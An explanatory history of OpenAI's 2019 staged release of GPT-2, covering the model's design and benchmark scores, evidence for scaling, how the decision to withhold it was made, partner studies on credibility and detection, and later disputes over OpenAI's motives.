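# GPT-2's staged release and the spread of belief in scaling language models

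## What GPT-2 was and what it showed about scale

GPT-2 is a computer program that writes text. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, citing the risk of misuse. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. The nine-month delay made GPT-2 famous well outside computer science. Researchers also learned from GPT-2 that a design OpenAI had published the year before became markedly more capable, with few changes, when it was made larger and trained on more text.

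AI companies later spent very large sums on that recipe. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. The staged release may have helped spread the belief behind this spending, since a laboratory that calls its own model dangerous also advertises it as powerful. Or people may have come to believe in scaling because of the model itself, and the dispute over its release may have added little. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing what the model was and what its scores showed.

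### How a language model works

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. Researchers call these pieces tokens. Given the words "the cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, high for "mat" and low for "of". To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of all these single predictions:

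p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the tokens in order, and the upright bar reads "given".

A model's parameters are the numbers that determine its predictions, and their count is the usual measure of the model's size. They start at random values. During training, the computer compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The weights are the file that holds the trained parameters, and anyone who has that file can run the model.

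GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Each layer uses a step called attention to weigh earlier tokens by how much they matter for the current prediction. Older designs processed the tokens of a training passage one at a time, but a transformer can process them all at once. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, and it made training on far more text practical.

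Perplexity, the standard score for prediction, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each correct token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The measure is still in use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the varied methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence of a predictor trained on a very large amount of data, and proposed perplexity as a common measure for all developers.

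### A larger GPT-1

OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018 and made its weights public. It had trained the model for a month on one machine with eight graphics processors, using about 5 gigabytes of text from a few thousand books. The model then needed a second round of training, on labelled examples, for each task. OpenAI had also noticed that the model could begin to do some tasks without the second round, and that it did them better as its next-word prediction improved. In its announcement, OpenAI pointed to "significant room for improvement" from more computing power and data.

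GPT-2 tested that remark. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes it as "a direct scale-up of GPT", with more than ten times the parameters and data. (OpenAI gave the sizes of the two datasets as 5 and 40 gigabytes, which makes the increase in data closer to eight times.) The text came from 8 million web pages. To find pages worth reading without paying people to choose them, OpenAI collected links posted on the discussion site Reddit that had received at least three points from other users.

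Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) listed a few changes to the design in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper that accompanied the announcement. They moved a normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, to the start of each sub-block, and added one more at the end. They scaled down some of the starting values to allow for the greater depth. The vocabulary grew to 50,257 tokens, and the longest passage the model could take in doubled from 512 tokens to 1,024. These adjustments help a bigger network to train, and very little in them could count as a new mechanism that explains GPT-2's abilities.

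The authors trained four models on the same data. The smallest was the same size as GPT-1, and the second smallest was the same size as the largest version of BERT, Google's leading language model of late 2018.

| Original label | Corrected label | Layers | Width | Weights public from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 124M | 12 | 768 | February 2019 |
| 345M | 355M | 24 | 1,024 | May 2019 |
| 762M | 774M | 36 | 1,280 | August 2019 |
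| 1,542M | 1,558M | 48 | 1,600 | November 2019 |

The double labels have confused readers ever since. OpenAI had switched to the corrected figures by its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). A note in the *gpt-2* code repository attributes the change to "an error" in the original counts, without further explanation. RubbaBoy's modified copy of the code, also called *gpt-2*, accepts both 117M and 124M as model names and lists the full model as 1558M.

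Somebody probably counted the GPT-2 models' parameters using GPT-1's vocabulary of roughly 40,000 tokens, which OpenAI had since enlarged. A model keeps one row of parameters for each token in its vocabulary, and the row is as long as the model is wide. For the same four models, the old labels are 7, 10, 12 and 16 million parameters lower than the new ones. Dividing each difference by the model's width gives between nine and ten thousand rows, which is about the number of tokens that OpenAI added.

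### The records

OpenAI tested GPT-2 zero-shot, that is, on tasks for which it had received no specific training. Its rivals on most of these tests had trained on text from the same source as the test. A model that had read only general web pages should have been at a disadvantage, and yet the full model set new records on seven of the eight language-modelling datasets that Radford and colleagues tried. These are some of the scores, by original label:

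| Test | Earlier record | 117M | 345M | 762M | 1,542M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, accuracy (%) | 59.23 | 45.99 | 55.48 | 60.12 | 63.24 |
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 99.8 | 35.13 | 15.60 | 10.87 | 8.63 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns (%) | 85.7 | 87.65 | 92.35 | 93.45 | 93.30 |
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 39.14 | 29.41 | 22.76 | 19.93 | 18.34 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 |
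| One Billion Word, perplexity | 21.8 | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 |

The jump looks the most dramatic on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 often proposed words that could continue the sentence but not end it, so Radford and colleagues added a filter to remove such words, which raised its accuracy from 52.66% to 63.24%. The earlier record-holder had a different restriction, choosing only among words that appeared in the passage, so the two systems' accuracies are not quite comparable. But perplexity fell from 99.8 to 8.6, which is too large a drop for such details to explain.

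The Winograd Schema Challenge tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns. GPT-2 scored 70.7%, compared with an earlier best of 63.7% and more than 92% for people. The test has 273 questions, so the improvement amounts to about 19 more correct answers, and OpenAI's researchers advised caution in interpreting the result. They also checked whether test questions had appeared in GPT-2's training data. For most datasets the overlap was small. When they removed every LAMBADA passage with any overlap, accuracy dropped from 63.2% to 62.9%.

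GPT-2 did badly on the One Billion Word benchmark, with nearly twice the perplexity of the best earlier system. The benchmark's makers had shuffled its sentences, which destroys the long-range context that GPT-2 relied on. The table in the announcement listed only record-setting results, as OpenAI stated above it, so readers had to open the paper to find this one.

### How much of this came from size

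GPT-2 differed from earlier systems in its data as well as its size, so a record by a large model does not prove that size produced it. Comparing the four GPT-2 models helps show how much the data mattered. The 117M model, no larger than GPT-1, already beat the old records on WikiText-2, LAMBADA perplexity and the Children's Book Test. Better and more varied text must account for much of that improvement. But only the 1,542M model beat the record on WikiText-103, and only the two largest models beat the record for LAMBADA accuracy.

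OpenAI trained all four models on the same data and tuned each model's training separately, so the differences between the table's columns mostly reflect size. Almost every score improved with each increase in size. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* says that performance rose with capacity "in a log-linear fashion", meaning that multiplying the parameter count by a given factor yields roughly the same improvement each time. This holds fairly well on WikiText-103, where each doubling of the parameters cut perplexity by roughly 15 to 20%. It holds less well on LAMBADA, where accuracy rose by about six points per doubling between the two smallest models, then by four, then by three. On the Children's Book Test, accuracy on common nouns fell slightly between the third model and the largest, though it was already close to the human score of 96%.

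Results from four models, the largest about 13 times the size of the smallest, were weak evidence for a law relating size to performance, but they gave good reason to expect that a larger model would do better still. All four models also underfitted their training data, which strengthened that expectation. A model with too many parameters for its data tends to memorise it, and then predicts its training text much better than new text. GPT-2 predicted the two about equally well, and its performance on both improved with size. Held-out perplexity was still falling when training stopped, so the experiments had not reached a limit for either model size or training time.

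In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI hypothesised that since tasks such as translation are part of general language modelling, "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data". It added that others had published similar hypotheses.

### The weak results

GPT-2 did poorly on the tasks in that sentence. Its English-to-French translations scored 5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, slightly below word-by-word substitution from a dictionary. Its French-to-English translations scored 11.5, while the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. Radford and colleagues got it to summarise news stories by adding "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") after each article. The summaries averaged 21.4 on the usual overlap measure, compared with 21.0 for three random sentences from the article and 31.6 for its first three sentences. GPT-2 answered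 4.1% of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look things up in documents managed 30 to 50%. It did better at reading comprehension. On a set of conversational questions about a document, it scored 55, matching or beating three of the four reference systems that had been trained on the task, though people score 89. Some of its success came from crude shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the text. Radford and colleagues judged its performance without further training "far from use-able" in practice.

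These scores were too low to threaten specialised systems, but some of the details pointed to improvement. The smallest model had answered fewer than 1% of the factual questions correctly, and the full model answered 5.3 times as many. The translation score came from a model whose makers had tried to remove all non-English pages, leaving about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. Removing the "TL;DR:" prompt lowered the summary score by 6.4 points, so the model was responding to the request in some way. Nobody had programmed or trained it to do any of these tasks. In February 2019, the case for scale rested far more on trends like these than on anything useful GPT-2 could do, and readers who weren't already looking for such trends could easily miss them.

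Readers needed no special training to appreciate GPT-2's samples of generated text. The model could continue an invented news item about talking unicorns for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI disclosed that it had picked the published samples by hand. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of the attempts were reasonable, and the failures included descriptions of fires burning under water. The staged release made it clearer how much the quality of the writing depended on the model's size. Solaiman and colleagues reported that Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University had shown readers hand-selected news stories by the three largest models. Readers found the 355M model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The figure was around 75% for both the 774M model and the full model, similar to real articles from the *New York Times*. A second study, which used an automatic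 filter instead of hand selection, also found a smaller gap between the two largest models than between the 355M and 774M models.

Automated detection showed a steadier trend. A simple detector could tell the small model's text from human writing 88% of the time and the full model's only 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So the last doubling in size still made the text statistically more like human writing, but human readers barely noticed. Belief in scaling could therefore spread differently depending on how people compared the two largest models, since a researcher who plotted their perplexities would have found a good deal of evidence for scale and a journalist who read their outputs would have found little.

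### Three forms of belief in scale

"Belief in scale" covers claims of very different strength, and evidence for the modest ones does not automatically support the bold one.

The weak form of the belief in scaling is that larger models, with more data and computing power, score better. Many researchers who trained language models accepted something like this before GPT-2. OpenAI had made a similar remark about GPT-1 in June 2018, and the larger version of BERT had outperformed the smaller one. GPT-2 extended the pattern past a billion parameters and to tasks it had not been specifically trained for.

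The middle form adds that the gains are predictable, so researchers can measure small models, draw the curve and use it to estimate how well a larger one will do. In early 2019 only a few specialists held this view. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had shown in 2017 that the error of several kinds of network falls along regular curves as data and model size grow. Radford and colleagues cited that work and claimed that similar trends held for GPT-2's tasks, while conceding that their own results were "much noisier". OpenAI did not publish its formulas for language models, the scaling laws, until January 2020.

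The strong form holds that scale is the main road to general AI, meaning systems that can do most of what people can do intellectually, and that it therefore deserves very large budgets. OpenAI did not argue this in the announcement or the paper, and GPT-2 was a small investment by later standards, since the computing power to train it cost about $43,000. Some people at OpenAI already leaned towards the strong form, but later reactions suggest it was rare in the field. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 essay, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen recalls that GPT-3 met "much scoffing" in May 2020 over the waste of training so large a model for moderate gains. Two years later, Branwen writes, scaling was "still a minority paradigm" among researchers. Branwen is an early and committed advocate of scaling, and was giving an impression rather than a measurement. Still, if many researchers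 scoffed at a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2, then GPT-2 cannot have converted most of them to the strong form fifteen months earlier.

Later evidence supports the weak and middle forms better than the strong one taken literally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, read the company's published scores as showing little change in next-word prediction between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. On this reading, almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from further training after the prediction stage and from teaching models to reason at length. Prediction then began to improve faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed set of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about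 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Greater size is only one possible cause, since better methods can also improve prediction with the same computing power. None of this evidence existed in 2019, so whether or not it shows that people were right about scaling, it cannot explain why they believed in it then.

### What to compare the release with

To say that the staged release spread belief in scale is to say that there would have been less of it otherwise. "Otherwise" can mean at least three things:

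- **Full open release.** OpenAI publishes the same paper and samples in February 2019, together with the weights of all four models, and gives no warning.
- **A paper with no warning.** OpenAI publishes the paper and the smallest model, keeps the larger ones without comment, and does not mention misuse. Companies often treated their models this way, and it rarely made news.
- **No GPT-2.** OpenAI does not build the model, or never makes it public.

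Write B for the amount of belief in scale in some audience at some date. Two differences then divide up what GPT-2 did:

release effect = B(what happened) − B(full open release)

model effect = B(full open release) − B(no GPT-2)

The release effect is the change in belief caused by withholding GPT-2 and warning about it, with the model held fixed. The model effect is the change that GPT-2's abilities would have caused regardless of how OpenAI released it. Together they make up the episode's whole influence. The best date for comparing them is shortly before May 2020, because from then on GPT-3 was also changing beliefs.

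The release effect can be split further by considering a case in which OpenAI published the paper and held back the larger models but gave no warning. Comparing this case with what happened isolates the effect of the warning, while comparing it with a full open release isolates the effect of withholding the weights, which could well have been negative. For nine months most outsiders could not run the full model. From May 2019 OpenAI shared it with partners in the AI and security communities, and it also published raw output from all four models, about 250,000 samples for each model and setting. Anyone could read those samples, but most people who might have been persuaded by trying their own prompts on the full model could not do so. If that loss outweighed the publicity, the staged release slowed the spread of belief in scale. Withholding the model could also have helped spread that belief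 by giving people a reason to build it themselves.

The two effects are not fully independent. A warning about a program that wrote gibberish would have persuaded nobody, so any effect the warning had depended partly on GPT-2's samples. Because the definition holds the model fixed, this joint effect counts as part of the release effect. That is the right choice for judging OpenAI's decision, which concerned a model that already existed, but it makes the release effect look larger than the effect publicity would have had without a capable model.

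GPT-2 was not far ahead of what others could build, which complicates the model effect. OpenAI acknowledged in February 2019 that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce its results, and in May it wrote that systems like the 345M model were "well within the reach of many actors already". Without GPT-2, another laboratory would probably have published a comparable model before long. Part of the model effect, then, is that people learned GPT-2's lesson some months earlier than they otherwise would have.

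Each subtraction also has to use the same audience and the same form of belief on both sides. A newspaper reader who learned that a program was too dangerous to publish learned that it was powerful, but might never have learned that its power came from its size. For that reader, the warning raised belief in AI without changing belief in scale. A researcher or investor who followed the same headline to the announcement would have found the scale-up described in its third paragraph.

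## How OpenAI decided to withhold the full model

OpenAI had warned almost a year before GPT-2 that it expected to publish less of its work. The thinking behind that warning went back at least to February 2018, when researchers mainly from Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how people might deliberately use AI to do harm. Earlier warnings about advanced AI had mostly concerned machines that might pursue goals their makers never intended. Miles Brundage, who joined OpenAI's policy team later that year, was the report's lead author. The co-authors included Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work, and Dario Amodei, who was its research director by the time of GPT-2.

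*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that the same program can serve both attackers and defenders, as software that searches for security flaws does. It also noted that AI spreads quickly. Researchers often publish their code with their papers, and others reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. The report therefore asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication for security reasons, but did not settle the question.

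OpenAI gave a partial answer in its Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, where it said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". No other prominent AI laboratory was making this argument in public at the time, according to Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work. An OpenAI employee who had co-written the 2018 report told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" on publication norms and that acting on them is harder. So some of OpenAI's staff already wanted to try a more cautious kind of release, and they were able to do so with GPT-2.

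### Alarm inside the laboratory

Shevlane reconstructed the decision in a study based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, conducted between 2019 and 2021 and cited under pseudonyms. "Cameron", a senior member of OpenAI, said that almost every release decision there began with a lot of people trying out whatever the company had built. In 2018 they were trying out GPT-2 and asking people whether "deep fakes for text" were a concern. Deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos made with AI. Many of the people they asked were confused, and the samples in particular worried them. Some told Cameron not to release the model before the US midterm elections that November. Another interviewee from OpenAI mentioned the misinformation that had spread on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections.

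GPT-2 improved as its training went on. Around December or January, Cameron sat in an airport using it to generate fake news about Brexit and Theresa May, the British prime minister, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron posted samples on OpenAI's internal chat, noting which ones had come out on the first attempt, and colleagues became much more alarmed. OpenAI's announcement lends some support to Cameron's recollection, since it named Brexit and Miley Cyrus as subjects that GPT-2 handled well.

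Samples like these were good evidence that GPT-2 wrote fluently, but they gave little reason to think that propagandists lacked writers or that spammers would prefer the program to their existing methods. Five years later, Clark conceded in his AI newsletter (*Import AI 375*, 2024) that OpenAI had forecast the right malicious uses but had not done enough experiments to justify each one.

OpenAI had motives besides fear of misuse. Cameron told Shevlane that withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing", and "Robin", from OpenAI's policy team, likewise spoke of symbolism. The staff expected progress to speed up. Cameron argued that the field had to start changing its publication habits while the change still seemed like a joke, or it would not be ready in five years, when the habits would matter. Cameron also said that the staff had known how badly other researchers would take the decision.

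Competition added some urgency. In January 2019, researchers at Google published a post about Transformer-XL, a related design, and listed generating realistic, long articles among its exciting potential applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI concluded that Google would soon have a similar system and would present it without a warning. "We should try and frame this," Cameron remembered thinking. According to Shevlane, OpenAI had to move first because withholding an ability achieves nothing once others have published it, and because the first laboratory to describe the ability has the best chance of setting the terms of the debate.

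Cameron was speaking in about 2020, after a year of criticism, and had reason to make the decision look far-sighted. But someone defending the decision would be unlikely to invent a wish to get ahead of Google and frame the story, so this part of the account is probably reliable. It also means that OpenAI wanted people to discuss its withholding of the model.

Clark was open about this in an interview on the day of the announcement, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released on its podcast the following month as *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope...* (2019). Clark compared OpenAI to a company whose lawn mower sometimes drips oil on the grass. Most manufacturers would not build their press strategy around the leak, Clark said, but OpenAI had done roughly that because it knew journalists thought AI's risks got too little coverage. Its hypothesis was that a better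 discussion would follow.

### What OpenAI announced

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published the technical paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. "We are not releasing the dataset, training code, or GPT-2 model weights," OpenAI wrote of the rest. The weights alone would have been enough to run the full model, while the dataset and training code would have let anyone with enough computing power train a copy. Without that data and code, anyone trying to reproduce the model had to collect millions of web pages and rewrite the training program. This was laborious but required no secret knowledge, since the paper described the method.

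OpenAI gave "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as its reason and listed four examples:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or fake posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, that is, messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money

People could already do all of these things by hand, but OpenAI wrote that GPT-2, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, implied that fake content was becoming cheaper to produce. Brundage told 80,000 Hours that the samples were impressive because they were coherent and because the model could produce them faster than any person and in far greater numbers.

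The list left out some plausible harms. Shevlane observes that governments could use language models to monitor what people write, but that BERT and similar models already classified text about as well as GPT-2. Withholding GPT-2 could not have prevented that use. A laboratory that delays a model for safety has to find a danger that is both serious and new. GPT-2's new ability was writing, so OpenAI warned about the ability that newspaper readers could judge most easily.

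Because others could reproduce the model, OpenAI claimed only that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. It also urged governments to track the abilities and social effects of AI more systematically. OpenAI published the small model under a standard open-source licence, with a request that people use GPT-2 responsibly and label its output. Shevlane doubts that this request was legally binding and knows of no attempt to enforce it.

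OpenAI was openly unsure about the decision in its announcement. It called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer before telling the public. It described its own discussion of the decision as an experiment too, and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It was more confident that AI researchers would eventually have to settle when to publish and when not to, a question biologists and security researchers had long debated.

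### "Too dangerous to release"

The best-known phrase about GPT-2, "too dangerous to release", appeared in headlines but not in OpenAI's announcement. On the day of the announcement, *The Guardian* published *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release* (2019), which credited the judgement to the model's creators. By the next day, *The Independent* had published Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), whose headline omitted "may be".

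The phrase came back in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) puts "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, as something OpenAI declared in 2019. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus calls the original announcement the "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post" and points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark, who all later co-founded Anthropic, helped write it. People in 2026 commonly went further and attributed the phrase to Dario Amodei himself.

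Amodei signed the February 2019 announcement and so shares responsibility for its warnings. But when The Guardian quoted Amodei on what made GPT-2 groundbreaking, Amodei talked about size, saying that the models were "12 times bigger" than the previous best and that the dataset was 15 times bigger and much broader. Clark explained the caution in a remark reproduced in BetaNews' *Fake news* (2019), saying that OpenAI had to experiment to find out what such models could and could not do, and that many people outside the company were better at imagining malicious uses. "Too dangerous to release" is a fair guess at what a company must think if it withholds a model over misuse, but it presents as established something OpenAI said it did not yet know.

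### Who made the decision

People often credit OpenAI's policy team with the decision, and there is good evidence that policy staff supplied the reasoning. Brundage and Clark had helped write the 2018 report that raised the question of delayed publication. On the day of the announcement, they and Amanda Askell, a philosopher on the team, explained the decision to 80,000 Hours. Brundage said that laboratories had kept models to themselves before, but that OpenAI was doing something new by explicitly giving possible misuse as its reason and announcing the decision openly, hoping to start a debate and establish a norm. Askell stressed honesty, saying that people who disagreed could at least see how OpenAI had reached its decision.

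Shevlane's account supports the same conclusion, but Cameron and Robin both seem to have belonged to the policy team, and people tend to remember their own part in a decision best. Even so, Cameron said that concern grew as people across the company used the model, and did not describe a plan that the policy team drew up and handed to the researchers.

The announcement's byline also suggests a joint decision. It lists Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, who are also the first two names on the technical paper, followed by Dario and Daniela Amodei, Clark, Brundage, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder. At least four of the seven were researchers or research leaders, and Askell is not listed. The byline does not show who first proposed withholding the model, but Radford, Dario Amodei and Sutskever were senior enough that they could probably have refused to sign a policy they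 opposed.

Amodei's position makes it especially hard to treat policy staff and researchers as opposing sides. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a book by the journalist Karen Hao to describe Amodei as co-leader of the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei had also co-written the 2018 report on malicious use, so one of the people most responsible for scaling up the model had been thinking for at least a year about what others might do with such systems. Hao's reporting on Amodei's role in building GPT-2 does not establish who wanted to withhold it.

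The policy team's leading role is clearer in the months that followed. Brundage is listed first on the update that OpenAI added in May, which also names Askell. The final report lists its authors in descending order of contribution. The first four (Irene Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and Askell) worked on policy at OpenAI, Radford is seventh, and Sutskever and the Amodeis are not listed. Most likely, policy staff provided the argument for withholding GPT-2, research leaders agreed to it, and policy staff then ran the experiment.

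OpenAI also showed drafts of the announcement to outsiders, and it thanked eleven people for comments. Three of them, including the co-founders Greg Brockman and John Schulman, worked at OpenAI, and a fourth, Tasha McCauley, sat on its board. The other seven were the investor Kai-Fu Lee, two law professors (Ryan Calo and Rebecca Crootof), three specialists in AI policy (Allan Dafoe, Jeffrey Ding and Brian Tse) and Sam Bowman, who studied language models at New York University. Dafoe and Crootof had co-authored the 2018 report. The panel was reasonable for questions of law and international politics, but it included hardly anyone from the field whose customs OpenAI was about to break, and whose researchers objected the loudest.

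### From a refusal to a schedule

In February OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, and did not promise any further releases. The term "staged release" first appeared in the May update, where OpenAI defined it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with pauses to study the effects of each. OpenAI's later accounts apply the term to the whole nine months, which makes the February announcement look more like the first step of a plan than it did at the time.

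| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What it said would come next |
|---|---|---|
| February | The 124M model, code for generating text, the paper | A further public discussion in six months |
| May | The 355M model, sample outputs from all four models, a basic detector of GPT-2's text | Larger models, if research on bias, detection and misuse gave it enough confidence |
| August | The 774M model, a first version of the final report, a template agreement for sharing models | The full model "in a few months", unless partners' findings or misuse changed the plan |
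| November | The full model, a better detector, a document on the model's limits and biases | Nothing further: this was the last stage |

The difference matters when measuring the release effect, because the February headlines reported a refusal with no end date, and most of the public never heard about the schedule that replaced it.

In May, OpenAI listed what it had considered in choosing to publish the 355M model, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help that took, how soon others might publish something similar, and the demand for good uses. OpenAI gave no formula for weighing these considerations and said it remained uncertain about some of them.

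Other groups' work became a bigger factor in OpenAI's decision as the year went on. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a model of the full size. By November, others had released larger language models, so withholding the full GPT-2 no longer kept much from anyone. OpenAI explained then that it had kept to its schedule anyway, partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

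### What the partners found

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four research groups access to the unreleased models, either under a legal agreement that barred commercial use or through a secure interface for generating text. A team at the University of Oregon studied the model's biases. One at the University of Texas at Austin examined how easily software could detect GPT-2's output after further training on a particular kind of text. The other two, at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, looked more directly at whether GPT-2 could help a propagandist.

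In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers in Kreps and McCain's survey at Cornell found GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had generated the stories with GPT-2 and chosen which ones to show readers. OpenAI defended this as a simulation of real disinformation campaigns, in which propagandists would also choose which drafts to publish. The 72% figure therefore reflects both GPT-2's writing and a person's selection, and GPT-2 alone would presumably have scored lower.

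In November OpenAI added Cornell's credibility scores, out of ten, for the three largest models:

| Model | Credibility score | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | |
| 774M | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B (the full model) | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the second brought less than a third of the gain of the first. OpenAI said the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. That inference is sound within limits, because if readers found the full model's stories barely more convincing than those of a model already public, withholding it did little to protect them.

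Scaling could still have been improving the model in ways the surveys could not detect. Readers doubted about one in six real newspaper articles, so a model whose stories did nearly as well had little room to improve on this test, however much better its writing became. The surveys also did not measure how much effort it took to produce a credible story. In May OpenAI had described the full model's advantage as the "ease of generating coherent text". A better model should produce a usable story in fewer attempts, which would make propaganda cheaper even if the finished stories looked the same to readers.

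In August, OpenAI said that Cornell's results on the credibility of GPT-2's text, along with similar results from another group, made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. It released the 774M model in the same post, so other considerations must have outweighed this evidence. In November, Cornell's comparison between model sizes made OpenAI less cautious. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be worryingly convincing yet hardly more convincing than its predecessor.

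The Middlebury team, from the institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, further trained versions of GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. It showed that these versions could produce synthetic propaganda for each position. Automatic detectors were not very accurate on this material, though the team thought they could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The study did not establish whether any extremists wanted to use GPT-2 in this way.

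By November OpenAI had built a detector that caught the full model's text about 95% of the time, but it judged that rate too low to use without other evidence. In August it had estimated that a working system would probably need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. To see why, suppose that one post in a hundred on a website is machine-written and the rest are written by people, and that a detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. Out of 10,000 posts, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flags 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about five out of every six accusations are false.

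### Looking for misuse

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three groups: amateurs with few resources, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded teams such as those working for governments. They found some talk of misuse among the first two groups but no sign of anyone writing code for it. Most of those who discussed it seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May.

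The researchers believed that media attention after the February announcement had started the talk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, meaning that a warning can direct people to the thing it warns about. The effect seems to have been small and short-lived, at least where OpenAI could observe it. OpenAI could not see much of what governments did, although it knew that several had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

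Because the public had only the smaller models for most of the period, the absence of visible misuse cannot establish what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. It does count against the idea that many unskilled people were waiting for such a tool. Clark later gave a plausible reason. OpenAI had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, but few organisations had similar skill or resources. Large-scale misuse became possible only with later programs that anyone could operate. Clark wrote in 2024 that everything on the February list had since happened, but mostly with much better systems, much later, and with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected.

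### The dispute over motive

GPT-2's writing was impressive for 2019 but often incoherent, so OpenAI's reasons for treating it so carefully are not obvious. Many critics suspected a publicity stunt. People who were at OpenAI have given other, conflicting explanations.

By Clark's account, OpenAI's staff were reacting to the models they expected to follow GPT-2 as well as to GPT-2 itself. When they looked at GPT-2, he wrote, they also saw every later model that they could build "by simply scaling it up". OpenAI had begun the research that led to its scaling laws around the same time, and the staff expected the trend across GPT-2's four sizes to continue.

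Clark wrote this after GPT-3 and ChatGPT had made the expectation look prescient, so hindsight may have shaped his memory. But OpenAI's 2019 announcement supports his account. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected its concerns to "grow over time" and that performance should improve with more computing power and data. Cameron's remarks to Shevlane about preparing for more capable systems also fit. If Clark is right, belief in scale, at least in its weak form and perhaps in its middle one, helped cause the staged release before the release could have spread that belief.

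OpenAI offered a less flattering explanation in a March 2025 post on its approach to safety. It wrote that its staff had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, they could learn little directly from weaker systems and could only use them to rehearse. OpenAI said this was why it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. It now saw progress as continuous and preferred iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards over time.

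Brundage, who had left the company by then, objected publicly, according to Nolan's (2025) *Fortune* article, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage wrote that GPT-2's release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. Brundage also wrote that the belief in a sudden jump had not motivated the decision, and thought the post set up a dangerous burden of proof, under which the company would keep releasing products unless people with concerns had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

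A remark Brundage made in 2019 supports him on the central point. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, on the day of the announcement, he criticised "overly confident" views that AI would not matter much until it suddenly mattered enormously, and said that the evidence increasingly pointed to a more gradual world. So at least one of the people behind the decision did not hold the belief that OpenAI later gave as the reason for it. The remark does not show what Sutskever, Amodei or Radford thought.

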